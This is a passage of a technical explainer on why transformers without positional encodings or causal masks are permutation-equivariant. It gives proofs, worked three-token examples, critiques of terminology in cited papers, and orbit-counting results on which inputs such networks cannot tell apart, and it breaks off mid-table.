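# Permutation invariance in transformers: when token order has no effect, and which inputs a symmetric network can tell apart

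## Tokens, attention and two kinds of symmetry

A function is permutation-invariant if reordering its input never changes its output. Counting the words in a sentence is permutation-invariant, but identifying the biter is not, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words and describe different events. Transformers, the neural network design behind current large language models, are built around attention, an operation that ignores word order. Without something extra to mark position, a transformer treats "dog bites man" as an unordered collection of three words.

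Language models normally include such a device. The common ones are positional encodings, which add information about a token's position to its vector or to the attention scores, and the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. A network with neither is simple enough for exact theorems about which inputs it cannot tell apart, whatever its weights.

### From tokens to a layer

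A token is one element of the input sequence, such as a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image. The network represents each token as a vector of d numbers. For text, this vector comes from a learned table, so two copies of "dog" start out with identical vectors. The vectors for n tokens form a matrix X with n rows and d columns, where row i, written x_i, is the vector for token i.

Attention first computes three vectors from each token: a query q_i = x_i W_Q, a key k_i = x_i W_K and a value v_i = x_i W_V. The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned and are the same for every token. Scardapane (2024), in *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*, explains the names by comparing attention to a dictionary in a programming language. A dictionary returns the value whose key exactly matches the query, while attention returns a weighted sum of all the values, with more weight on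 those whose keys match the query better.

The score for tokens i and j is the dot product of query i with key j, divided by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a query. Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, gives the reason for the division. If the entries of queries and keys behave like draws from a standard normal distribution, their dot product has variance d_k, so longer vectors would produce wilder scores, and dividing by √d_k brings the variance back to 1. A function called the softmax then turns the scores of one query into positive weights that sum to 1:

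```
s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k
a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + ... + exp(s_in))
output for token i = a_i1 v_1 + ... + a_in v_n
```

The output is a weighted average of the values. In *Transformer Dissection*, Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) identified this operation with the kernel smoother, an older statistical tool that estimates a quantity at one point by averaging observations, weighted by their similarity to that point. They also noted that the operation does not depend on the order of the sequence.

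Suppose that in "dog bites man" the query for "bites" scores 2 against the key of "dog", 0 against its own key and 1 against the key of "man". The softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the new vector for "bites" is 0.67 v_dog + 0.09 v_bites + 0.24 v_man. The scores are the same for "man bites dog", because each depends only on the two vectors involved. The same three terms are added in a different order, which gives the same vector.

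Boué points out that every query, key and value is computed from a single token, and that tokens affect one another only through the attention scores and the softmax that normalises them. Word order could therefore enter the network in very few places.

The rest of the layer needs less explanation. A transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side, each with its own matrices, and combines their results with a further learned matrix W_O. A feed-forward block then transforms each token separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function φ to each entry of the result (these entries are the hidden units) and multiplies by a second matrix. Residual connections add the input of each block to its output. Layer normalisation, written LN, rescales the entries within one token's vector to a standard size. One layer takes X to X′ as follows:

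```
Z  = X + MHA(LN(X))
X′ = Z + FF(LN(Z))

MHA(X) = sum over heads h of  A_h X W_V,h W_O,h
A_h    = softmax( X W_Q,h (X W_K,h)ᵀ / √d_k )      softmax within each row
FF(x)  = φ(x W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2                  same weights for every row x
```

This version normalises before each block, while the original transformer normalised afterwards. According to Scardapane, the newer arrangement trains faster and more stably. The choice doesn't affect how the network treats token order, because both versions normalise each row separately.

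The network stacks L such layers, taking X⁽⁰⁾ as input and producing X⁽ᴸ⁾ as output. Adding layers lets tokens interact in richer ways. A single attention layer relates tokens in pairs, and Boué writes out the sums to show that two layers already involve triples.

The stack produces n vectors, one for each token, but most tasks need a single answer. The readout is the step that turns these vectors into that answer. One option is to average the rows of X⁽ᴸ⁾ and pass the average to a small classifier. Scardapane also describes a class token, an extra trainable vector added to the input as one more row, whose output row is used as the summary. The class token is an example of a marker token, a special token that occurs exactly once, at the start or end of the input. Language models usually predict the next word from the last row alone, and both *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*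 (2025) and *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) define their models that way.

### Invariant, equivariant or neither

A permutation σ is a reordering of the positions 1 to n. There are n! of them, and together they form the symmetric group S_n. In matrix notation a permutation becomes a permutation matrix P, an n-by-n grid of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying X by P on the left reorders its rows, so that row i of PX is x_σ(i). The matrix that turns "dog bites man" into "man bites dog" swaps the first and third rows:

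```
    0 0 1        x_dog        x_man
P = 0 1 0    P   x_bites  =   x_bites
    1 0 0        x_man        x_dog
```

A function f is permutation-invariant if f(PX) = f(X) for every input X and every permutation matrix P. A function with one output per token is permutation-equivariant if f(PX) = P f(X) for every X and P, which means that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way.

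Suppose three tokens are the numbers 5, 2 and 7, and P swaps the first and third to give 7, 2, 5. The sum is 14 in any order, so summing is invariant. Doubling each entry gives 10, 4, 14 before the swap and 14, 4, 10 after it. Reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way, so doubling is equivariant.

The function "take the first entry" is neither invariant nor equivariant. It returns 5 before the swap and 7 after, so it is not invariant, and it gives only one output for three tokens, so it cannot be equivariant. Giving every token a copy of the first entry is also neither. The outputs are 5, 5, 5 before the swap and 7, 7, 7 after, and no reordering of three fives produces a seven. Swapping the last two tokens would not change the first entry, but each property must hold for every permutation, so one failure is enough.

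Attention without positional information is equivariant, like the doubling example. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) writes this as SelfAttention(PX) = P · SelfAttention(X), where P reorders the rows of X. The same property holds for unmasked transformers of any depth, in which every position attends to every position. Invariance comes only from the readout. Averaging the rows of an equivariant network's output gives an invariant result, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Taking the last row does not, because it returns the vector of "man" for "dog bites man" and the vector of "dog" for "man bites dog".

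Papers often use "invariant" and "equivariant" loosely. Kong and colleagues write that every component of their transformer except the positional encoding is "permutation invariant", but their footnote defines the term by the equation for equivariance, f(ΠX) = Πf(X), where Π is the permutation. (They store tokens as columns, so their formulas are the transposes of those given here.) Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023) define both terms correctly in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, yet their introduction describes self-attention as "invariant to patch ordering". Cirrincione (2026) is looser still, writing in the abstract of *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* that a transformer with no positional signal treats every permutation of the input "as equivalent to the original". The theorem behind that phrase is about equivariance.

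Attention is sometimes called permutation invariant, probably in part because this is true for a single token. Scardapane observes that attention is invariant from the point of view of one token and equivariant for the matrix as a whole. The new vector for "bites" is the same however the other words are arranged around it. The output matrix, however, changes with word order, because its first row is the new vector for "dog" in "dog bites man" and for "man" in "man bites dog".

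The slip matters most when someone draws conclusions from it. Cirrincione infers that a transformer without positional signal cannot solve any order-sensitive task. That is true with an averaging readout, but with a last-row readout the same network can easily solve one such task, naming the last word. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) uses "invariant" correctly, for networks that output a single yes or no for a whole string. Without masks or position information, such a network recognises only permutation-invariant languages, so if it accepts a string, it accepts every reordering of it.

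### Reordering coordinates and hidden units

The word "permutation" turns up in two other results about neural networks, and neither has anything to do with word order.

One kind of symmetry concerns the d numbers inside each token's vector. Multiplying X, whose rows are the token vectors, on the right by a d-by-d permutation matrix P_C shuffles its columns. "Dog" is still the first token, but the entries of its vector move. A fixed network has no symmetry of this kind, because each column of X is multiplied by its own row of learned weights. Xu and colleagues prove that the network maps the shuffled input to the shuffled output if its weights change to match. Each main weight matrix W becomes P_C⁻¹ W P_C, with similar corrections for the normalisation and feed-forward parameters.

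Xu and colleagues tested a vision transformer, which uses image patches as tokens, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It scored 97.65% on normal inputs. It scored the same when they shuffled the tokens (rows) before the transformer layers and restored the order afterwards, without changing any weights. They shuffled after adding the positional encodings, so each patch kept its own position label. The test therefore confirms the algebra of equivariance but does not show that the model tolerates scrambled pictures. Shuffling the coordinates (columns) also left the score at 97.65%, provided that they shuffled the weights to match.

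When Xu and colleagues gave ordinary inputs to the network with shuffled weights, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. The same mismatch raised the perplexity of GPT-2, an early language model, from 48.55 to the order of ten million. Perplexity measures prediction error on text. They propose using P_C as a kind of key, so that a stolen model would be useless without it.

With multiple heads, *TokenMark* (2024), which builds a watermark on the same idea, needs P_C to respect the division of the coordinates into heads. The rule P_C⁻¹ W P_C shuffles the queries and keys as well as the token vectors, so an arbitrary P_C can move coordinates from one head to another. Any permutation works if W_Q, W_K and W_V are instead each multiplied by P_C⁻¹ on the left and W_O by P_C on the right, which changes only the side of each matrix that touches the token vectors.

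The other result concerns reordering hidden units while the input stays the same. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over its hidden units, where unit j contributes φ(x · w_j + b_j) a_j, with incoming weights w_j, a bias b_j and outgoing weights a_j. Swapping two units together with all their weights only reorders the terms of this sum, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains, so the list of parameters changes but the function does not. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a symmetry more generally as a transformation g of the parameters θ such that f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x. Attention heads can be reordered in the same way because their outputs are also summed, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*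 (2026) uses this freedom to align separately trained models before merging them.

For a plain feed-forward network with hidden layers of widths n_1 to n_L, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts at least n_1! × ... × n_L! equivalent settings produced by relabelling, a 1990 result it credits to Hecht-Nielsen. Two hidden layers of ten units each allow about 13 trillion.

Of these symmetries, only token reordering limits which inputs a transformer can tell apart, because it relates different inputs while the weights stay the same. Those trillions of relabellings relate different parameter settings that compute the same function, and a coordinate shuffle changes both the input and the weights.

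## Proof that an unmasked transformer ignores token order

Let T be an unmasked transformer without positional encodings. We show that T(PX) = P T(X) for every input matrix X and every permutation matrix P. The proof needs one fact about permutation matrices, PᵀP = I, where Pᵀ is the transpose of P and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by P on the left reorders rows, and multiplying by Pᵀ on the right reorders columns in the same way.

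### One attention layer

Reordering the tokens replaces X with PX. In one attention head, the queries Q = XW_Q then become PXW_Q = PQ. This holds because P multiplies X on the left and W_Q multiplies it on the right, so the two multiplications can be done in either order. The keys and values become PK and PV for the same reason.

The scores form an n-by-n matrix S, with the score of query i against key j in row i and column j. Each token supplies both a query and a key, so moving a token moves a row and a column of S:

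```
S′ = (PQ)(PK)ᵀ / √d_k = P (Q Kᵀ / √d_k) Pᵀ = P S Pᵀ

s′_ij = s_σ(i)σ(j)
```

The softmax then works row by row. In the reordered matrix, a row contains the same n scores as before in a different order, so the sum in the softmax's denominator is the same. *EquiFusion* (2026), a system for predicting human movement, rests its own equivariance proof on this property of the denominator. Each attention weight therefore keeps its value and moves along with its score, which gives A′ = P A Pᵀ. The last step multiplies the weights by the values:

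```
A′ V′ = (P A Pᵀ)(P V) = P A (PᵀP) V = P (A V)
```

The new output is the old output with its rows reordered. With several heads, each head's output is also multiplied on the right by a matrix W_O, which leaves P on the left. Every term in the sum over heads then begins with P, so P factors out.

*Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) gives this proof for a whole transformer block with any number of heads. Its formulas store tokens as columns, so P appears on the right, and they leave out layer normalisation.

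The proof does not depend on the dot product, because it only requires each entry to depend on just the two tokens involved. This remains true when Tsai and colleagues replace the exponentiated score with an arbitrary non-negative function of two token vectors.

### Three tokens, before and after a swap

Suppose the tokens are the one-dimensional vectors 0, 1 and 2, and a single attention head has W_Q = ln 2 (about 0.69), W_K = 1, W_V = 7 and W_O = 1. The score of tokens a and b is then ab ln 2, and its exponential is 2^(ab). The table shows the computation for the order 0, 1, 2 and for the order 2, 1, 0.

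```
token   exp(scores)     attention weights       value   output
  0      1   1   1      1/3    1/3    1/3          0       7
  1      1   2   4      1/7    2/7    4/7          7      10
  2      1   4  16      1/21   4/21  16/21        14      12

  2     16   4   1     16/21   4/21   1/21        14      12
  1      4   2   1      4/7    2/7    1/7          7      10
  0      1   1   1      1/3    1/3    1/3          0       7
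```

The output for token 1 is (1/7)·0 + (2/7)·7 + (4/7)·14 = 10. After the swap, the same three products appear in reverse order, so the sum is still 10. The outputs for token 0 and token 2 also stay the same, at 7 and 12.

The swap moves the columns of the weight matrix as well as the rows. If it moved only the rows, the first row would be 1/21, 4/21, 16/21, and applying it to the values 14, 7, 0 would give 2 instead of 12. Cirrincione mentions only the rows in proving the same theorem. The conclusion is right, but it does not follow from the step as written.

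A swap also doesn't reveal a common indexing mistake, because swapping twice restores the original order and a formula therefore gives the same result with σ or its inverse. Rotating the tokens to 1, 2, 0 reveals the difference. The outputs are 10, 12, 7, which matches the correct rule that output i of the reordered input equals output σ(i) of the original. Cirrincione's theorem instead equates output σ(i) of the reordered input with output i of the original. Here σ(1) = 2, so the second output would have to be 7, but it is 12. The printed formula holds only for reorderings that restore the original order when applied twice.

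### Any depth and any weights

Permutation equivariance is easier to prove for the other parts of a layer. Layer normalisation and the feed-forward block apply one fixed function to every row, so a row's position doesn't affect its output. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes applying one function to each element as the most important permutation-equivariant function. The biases in the feed-forward block add the same vector to every row, so reordering the rows doesn't change what is added to each. A residual connection adds two matrices whose rows have been reordered in the same way, and the sum is reordered in that way too, because PX + PY = P(X + Y).

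One full layer therefore takes PX to PX′ whenever it takes X to X′:

```
Z_new  = PX + MHA(LN(PX))  = PX + P MHA(LN(X))  = PZ
X′_new = PZ + FF(LN(PZ))   = PZ + P FF(LN(Z))   = PX′
```

If g and h are both equivariant, then h(g(PX)) = h(P g(X)) = P h(g(X)), so their composition h∘g is equivariant too. By induction, the same is true of any number of equivariant layers. Therefore, if an L-layer network maps X⁽⁰⁾ to X⁽ᴸ⁾, it maps the reordered input PX⁽⁰⁾ to PX⁽ᴸ⁾.

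The proof does not depend on the values of the weights, so the result holds for both randomly initialised and trained networks. Adding training data, layers, heads or coordinates cannot remove it. Order-blindness therefore differs from most weaknesses of neural networks, which a larger model can at least reduce.

Shuffling the tokens and later restoring their order doesn't change a model's outputs. Xu and colleagues proved that it also doesn't change the gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight. For a matrix W that multiplies token vectors Z, the gradient is ZᵀD, where D holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the product ZW. Shuffling turns Z into PZ and D into PD, and (PZ)ᵀ(PD) = ZᵀPᵀPD = ZᵀD.

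In exact arithmetic, then, training with and without shuffling should end with the same weights. Xu and colleagues tried both. A vision transformer reached 97.75% without shuffling and 97.73% with it, and a small version of BERT, a language model without a causal mask, reached 76.4% and 76.5%. Randomness between training runs would produce gaps of about this size.

### Averaging, reading the last position and labelling every token

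If the readout is an invariant function of the rows, such as their mean, sum or maximum, then the final output of an equivariant network is invariant. In the example, the outputs 7, 10 and 12 average to about 9.67 in any order. With such a readout, the network gives the same answer for all n! orderings of an input, which together make up the input's orbit.

Attention itself can serve as an invariant readout. The query in this case is a learned vector that does not come from any token, while the keys and values come from the tokens. The reordering then touches only one side of the score matrix, as *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) shows:

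```
softmax(Q (PK)ᵀ) PV = softmax(Q Kᵀ) PᵀP V = softmax(Q Kᵀ) V
```

With such a readout, the loss on PX equals the loss on X for every setting of the weights, so the gradients with respect to the weights are also equal. Differentiating loss(PX) = loss(X) with respect to the token vectors shows that those derivatives move with the tokens. Xu and colleagues call the invariance a "pseudo-invariance", arguing that it holds for outputs but not for gradients, but their argument wrongly assumes that the derivatives with respect to the token vectors stay in place when the tokens move.

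Reading the last position gives a weaker guarantee. Output n of the reordered input is output σ(n) of the original, so it stays the same whenever σ leaves the last token in place. This holds for (n − 1)! of the n! reorderings. Zuo and Guerzhoy (2024) state in *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* that, without positional encodings or a causal mask, a language model's prediction for token n + 1 is invariant to permutations of tokens 1 to n − 1. "Dog bites man" and "bites dog man" must give the same next-word prediction. In the numerical example, the last output is 12 for the orders 0, 1, 2 and 1, 0, 2, and 7 for the order 2, 1, 0.

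The weaker guarantee can still make a task impossible. Zuo and Guerzhoy use three-digit addition, with prompts such as "123+456=" and "321+546=". Both prompts contain the same characters and end in "=", so an unmasked network reading the last position must continue both in the same way. The sums are 579 and 867, and they have the model write answers backwards, so the correct first digits are 9 and 7. The network therefore gets at least one of them wrong.

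The "=" acts here as a marker token. It always comes last, so reordering the tokens before it doesn't change the output at the last position. Reading the output of a class token has the same effect, since the class token stays in place when the ordinary tokens are reordered.

The remaining case is a task that needs one output per token, such as labelling each word with its grammatical role. These outputs are only equivariant, meaning that if the words are reordered, each label moves with its word. The network therefore gives "dog" the same label in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", although "dog" is the subject of one and the object of the other.

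Training can favour the label that is right more often, because the words carry hints about their likely order. Cirrincione makes the related point, in a remark on the theorem, that different words may be typical of different positions, but an equivariant network cannot use this to produce outputs that depend on position.

### Equal tokens keep equal vectors

Suppose the same token occurs twice, as in "dog bites dog". Let P be the matrix that swaps the two occurrences. The rows it exchanges are identical, so PX = X, and equivariance gives

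```
T(X) = T(PX) = P T(X)
```

Swapping the first and third rows of the output matrix leaves it unchanged, so those rows are equal. A network cut off after l layers is also equivariant, so the same argument shows that two copies of a token, which start with the same vector, have equal vectors after every layer.

Li, Salehi and colleagues prove the one-layer version directly in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025). Equal tokens have equal queries, so they have equal scores against every key, equal attention weights and equal weighted averages. With the weights from the earlier example, the tokens 1, 1 and 2 have outputs 10.5, 10.5 and about 11.67.

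An order-blind network gives identical tokens identical output vectors, so an input with m distinct tokens produces at most m distinct output vectors, however long the input is. No readout can tell apart two tokens whose vectors are the same. The network therefore cannot label one "dog" in "dog bites dog" as the biter and the other as the bitten, or number the tokens of "a a a a" from 1 to 4.

Li and colleagues considered images, whose tokens are patches. If a picture contains two identical cars, matching patches of the two cars start with the same vector, and without positional encodings no layer could give them different vectors.

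Positional encodings make it possible to separate identical objects but don't guarantee that the separation lasts through every layer. Li and colleagues tested DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer with positional encodings, on an image of two identical red cars and a red boat. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. Before layer 12, the probe correctly kept the two cars apart. By the final layer, it scored many pairs of patches from different cars as belonging to one object. The error in predicting a patch's coordinates from its vector also rose sharply at layer 21, which fits their hypothesis that the model gradually loses exact position information. The car result comes from a single simplified image, so it is less clear how often this happens in ordinary pictures.

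### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the network has no positional signal, mask or dropout, uses the same weights at every position, does not normalise across positions, and computes in exact arithmetic. The three-token example is a convenient test of these assumptions. A network passes if reversing the input 0, 1, 2 produces the same outputs in reverse order.

Suppose a positional encoding adds 1 to whichever token stands third. The network then receives 0, 1, 3 for the order 0, 1, 2 and receives 2, 1, 1 for the order 2, 1, 0. These are different collections of numbers, so the outputs can differ. In general, permuting the tokens gives the input PX + E instead of P(X + E), where E holds the encodings. The two are equal for every permutation P only if all rows of E are the same.

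Some encodings instead add a matrix B to the scores. The proof then works only if PBPᵀ = B for every P. A permutation can map any pair of different positions to any other, so all off-diagonal entries of B must be equal, as must all diagonal entries. Such a matrix can change a token's score with itself differently from its scores with other tokens, but it can't encode how far apart two tokens are or which comes first.

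A causal mask has the same form. It adds 0 to the scores a position may use and minus infinity to the rest, so the entries above the diagonal differ from those below it. With this mask, the example's outputs are 0, 4.67 and 12 for the order 0, 1, 2, and 14, 11.67 and 7 for the reverse. These lists are not reorderings of each other, although the mask does not change their last entries, 12 and 7.

A mask doesn't invalidate the proof if it is reordered along with the tokens. Software often pads short texts with filler tokens so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and a padding mask stops the other tokens from attending to the filler. Xu and colleagues report that the padding mask in a widely used implementation of BERT broke the property, and they tested a small two-layer BERT instead. The shuffle probably moved the tokens but not the mask, which then hid real words and exposed filler.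 If the mask M is reordered too, becoming PMPᵀ, the scores become P(S + M)Pᵀ and the proof still holds. *EquiFusion* does the same in its graph layers, reordering the rows and columns of the matrix that records which nodes are connected whenever the nodes are reordered.

The third premise is that every position uses the same weights. If the third position used W_V = 14 while the others kept W_V = 7, the outputs for 0, 1, 2 would be 11.67, 18 and 22.67. The outputs for 2, 1, 0 would stay at 12, 10 and 7, because the third token is 0 and its value is 0 under either weight.

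*Deep Sets* (2017), which introduced a network design for unordered inputs, shows that a simple layer that mixes n tokens through an n-by-n weight matrix is equivariant if and only if all the diagonal weights are equal and all the off-diagonal weights are equal. B had to meet this condition, which leaves two free weights however many tokens there are. Convolutions fail it because their weights depend on the distance between positions, and Xu and colleagues accordingly list sliding-window operations as the exception to their general result.

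The proof assumes that normalisation treats each token separately, which is stricter than necessary. It also holds if the network subtracts the average of all the tokens. For example, 0, 1, 2 becomes −1, 0, 1, and 2, 1, 0 becomes 1, 0, −1. The average doesn't depend on token order, so each token changes in the same way in either order. Xu and colleagues use this reasoning to cover both layer normalisation and batch normalisation, which computes its averages over many inputs.

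Normalisation breaks the symmetry when it has a separate learned scale and bias, or a separate average, for each position. The survey *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) likewise reports that preserving the symmetry requires a separate learned scale and bias for each feature, meaning each coordinate of the token vectors.

During training, dropout sets entries to zero at randomly chosen positions, regardless of which tokens are there. If it removes the value in third place, the order 0, 1, 2 loses a 14, while the reverse order loses a 0 and is unaffected. A single training pass can therefore violate equivariance and give two copies of "dog" different vectors. But every position is equally likely to lose an entry, so T(PX) has the same probability distribution as P T(X), and the noise carries no information about which "dog" came first. Developers normally switch dropout off after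 training, and the exact theorem then applies.

The last premise is false on real computers. They store most numbers to a fixed number of digits and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the terms. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.6. The effect is easier to see with three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

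A transformer sums over tokens in the denominator of the softmax, in the weighted average of the values and in an averaging readout. Reordering the tokens changes the order of these additions, so rounding can make the outputs differ in their last digits, and later layers can enlarge the difference. The difference is larger in the 16-bit formats common in big models, which keep only about two or three significant digits. This can change a model's answer when two candidate words have almost equal scores.

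These effects are usually small. Xu and colleagues repeated their shuffling test on a model that labels every pixel of an image, and its three accuracy measures were unchanged to two decimal places, at 83.12%, 48.75% and 60.09%. The internal vectors may still have differed, but by too little to affect the scores.

Rounding is less of a problem for the result about equal tokens. Two copies of "dog" in one input have the same query, and their outputs sum the same terms in the same order, so their vectors normally match to the last digit unless the hardware splits the sums differently for different rows.

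## Which inputs an order-blind network must treat as the same

A network that gives the same answer for every ordering of its tokens cannot tell a sequence from its reorderings. The set of all orderings of a sequence is called its orbit. The orbit of "aab" is aab, aba and baa. It has three members instead of 3! = 6 because swapping the two copies of "a" changes nothing. In general, a sequence of n tokens with m_1 copies of one token, m_2 of another and so on has n!/(m_1! m_2! ...) distinct orderings.

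Every sequence belongs to exactly one orbit. If two orbits shared a sequence, any member of one could be reordered into the shared sequence and then into any member of the other, so they would be the same orbit. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*, use the term "maximal invariant" for a function that is constant on each orbit and has different values for different orbits. Two examples are sorting the tokens alphabetically, which turns aab, aba and baa all into aab, and counting how often each token occurs. Every invariant function is a function of a maximal invariant, so a program given only the token counts could compute anything an invariant network can. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) extends this to random outputs. If all orderings of the input are equally likely, the output's probabilities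 don't depend on the input's order exactly when the output depends on the input only through the counts.

### Separation power

Orbits depend only on the inputs. To describe what networks do with them, Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Separation Power of Equivariant Neural Networks*, say that a function f separates two inputs α and β if f(α) ≠ f(β). A family of functions separates them if at least one member does, and otherwise the family identifies them. The family is typically everything that one architecture can compute as its weights vary. Its separation power is the list of pairs that it identifies:

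```
ρ(N) = { (α, β) : f(α) = f(β) for every f in the family N }
```

This list divides the inputs into classes that do not overlap, and the family identifies two inputs exactly when they share a class. This holds because the family identifies every input with itself, and if it identifies α with β, it identifies β with α. Also, if f(α) = f(β) and f(β) = f(γ) for every f in the family, then f(α) = f(γ) for every f.

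A family of functions can separate inputs into more classes than any one of its members can. Suppose one function gives the remainder when the number of a's in a ten-letter string of a's and b's is divided by 2, and another gives the remainder on division by 3. The first divides the strings into two classes and the second into three. Together they divide them into six, because two strings have the same pair of remainders exactly when their numbers of a's are equal or differ by 6.

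If every network in a family is permutation-invariant, each one gives the same output for any two orderings of the same tokens, so each orbit lies inside a single class. Any yes-or-no labelling that such a network produces, for example by testing whether its output is positive, must also be constant on every orbit.

### Counting orbits and labellings

There are 2^10 = 1,024 strings of length 10 over the tokens a and b. Two strings are in the same orbit if they have the same number of a's, which can be anything from 0 to 10, so there are 11 orbits. There are 2^1024 ways to label the strings yes or no, but an invariant network must give every string in an orbit the same label, so it can compute at most 2^11 = 2,048 of them. These include "has more a's than b's" and "has an even number of a's", which depend only on the number of a's, but not "starts with a" or "contains ab", which depend on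 order.

With k token types, an orbit corresponds to a multiset, which is a list of k counts that add up to n. One can draw such a list as n stars divided by k − 1 bars. For the types a, b and c, the drawing `**|*|` stands for two a's, one b and no c. Each drawing has n + k − 1 symbols, and choosing which of them are bars fixes the multiset, so there are C(n + k − 1, k − 1) orbits, where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from m.

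```
types k   length n   strings k^n    orbits C(n+k-1, k-1)
   2         10      1,024                   11
   3          3      27                      10
   4        100      1.6 × 10^60        176,851
  26         10      1.4 × 10^14    183,579,396
```

For a fixed number of types k, the number of strings grows exponentially with length n, while the number of orbits grows only like n^(k−1). A DNA sequence of 100 letters, each one of four types, takes 200 bits to write down, but its letter counts take only about 17.4. When there are many types and the strings are short, most tokens in a string differ from one another, and an orbit can have up to n! members. For ten-letter strings over the 26-letter alphabet, the average orbit contains about 769,000 strings.

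Reordering never changes the length of a string, so symmetry alone does not require a network to treat strings of different lengths as the same. The 2,046 binary strings of length 1 to 10 form 65 orbits. Attention can still merge some orbits of different lengths, such as those of "ab" and "aabb", because it averages over tokens. A later section covers this effect.

### How the readout changes the classes

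The figure of 11 assumes an invariant readout, such as an average over the output rows. If the network reads the last position instead, its answer can depend on the last token and the counts of the other nine. That gives 2 × 10 = 20 classes, or k · C(n + k − 2, k − 1) in general, and at most 2^20 labellings, about a million. The network can then detect "ends with a" but still not "starts with a".

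A causal mask does not change this number in a network with a single attention layer. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, distinguish attention heads whose scores depend only on position from "symbolic" heads, whose scores depend only on the tokens. Without positional encodings, a head is symbolic on every input, and the mask hides nothing from the last position, so the last output still does not depend on the order of the earlier tokens. With more layers, the mask does make a difference, because the earlier tokens' vectors then depend on their order.

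Adding a marker token at the end brings the number back to 11, because every string then ends with the same token. The formal model in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* uses such an end-of-string token.

If the answer is the whole output matrix, symmetry does not force the network to treat any two inputs as the same. A network that copies its input is equivariant, and it gives different matrices for any two different sequences. *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks* (Pacini, Petrache and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is misleading, using networks that apply one function to each token separately. This family includes the copying network, so it separates every pair of inputs, yet the first output depends only on the first token. The paper therefore defines entry-wise separation, which divides inputs into classes separately for each output position.

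When an unmasked transformer without positional encodings reads binary strings of length 10, each of its ten outputs can take at most 20 different values, because it depends only on its own token and the number of 1s among the other nine.

### Symmetry gives only an upper limit

Permutation invariance forces certain inputs into the same class, but it doesn't guarantee that any two inputs are in different classes. Constant functions are permutation-invariant, for example, and a family of them puts all 1,024 strings into one class, leaving only two of the 2,048 labellings, all yes and all no. The 11 classes and 2,048 labellings are therefore upper limits that an architecture may not reach.

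Graph neural networks give some pairs of graphs the same answer even though no renumbering of the nodes turns one graph into the other. These networks update each node's vector from the vectors of its neighbours, and the numbering of the nodes does not affect the result. According to Pacini, Petrache and colleagues, they can separate only those graphs that the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a standard procedure for comparing graphs, also separates. For example, a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles are different graphs, but every node in both has exactly two neighbours. If all nodes start with the same vector, their vectors stay equal, and the network gives both graphs the same answer. Whether a transformer can separate all inputs that are not reorderings of each other depends on its architecture, and the next section covers the theorems on that question.

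### Why approximation does not help

Neural networks rarely compute a target function exactly. They usually approximate it, and a larger network can often do so more closely. This does not help with inputs that the whole family identifies. Take a sequence of networks f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on that all agree on α and β, and suppose that their outputs converge to f at every input. Then

```
f(α) = lim f_m(α) = lim f_m(β) = f(β)
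```

The limit therefore also takes the same value on α and β. This holds even if the networks in the sequence become wider, deeper or better trained, as long as each belongs to the family. Pacini, Dong and colleagues state this as a basic fact about separation power. Pacini, Santin and colleagues (2025) show in *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks* that the converse fails, since two families with the same separation power can approximate different sets of functions.

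It is also easy to say how large the remaining error must be. Let h be any network with h(α) = h(β). By the triangle inequality,

```
|f(α) − f(β)|  ≤  |f(α) − h(α)| + |h(β) − f(β)|
```

If two inputs that the network must treat as the same have target values that differ by Δ, its error on at least one of them is Δ/2 or more. Suppose the target is 1 for strings that start with a and 0 for the rest. The strings "ab" and "ba" have targets 1 and 0, so every invariant network is off by at least 1/2 on one of them. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) gives a similar bound for equivariant models, whose worst error is at least proportional to the target's largest departure from the symmetry.

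### The cost for a yes-or-no task

The worst case is a poor guide to average performance, which depends on how often the conflicting inputs occur. An invariant classifier must give the same answer for every string in an orbit. If the question is again "does the string start with a?" and all binary strings of a given length are equally likely, its best choice for each orbit is the answer that is right for more of the orbit's members.

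At length 2, this answer is right for both "aa" and "bb". The strings "ab" and "ba" share an orbit, so it is right for one of them and wrong for the other. The best accuracy is 3 out of 4, or 75%. At length 10, the orbits contribute as follows:

```
number   strings    share that     best      strings
of a's   in orbit   start with a   answer    right
   0         1           0%        no           1
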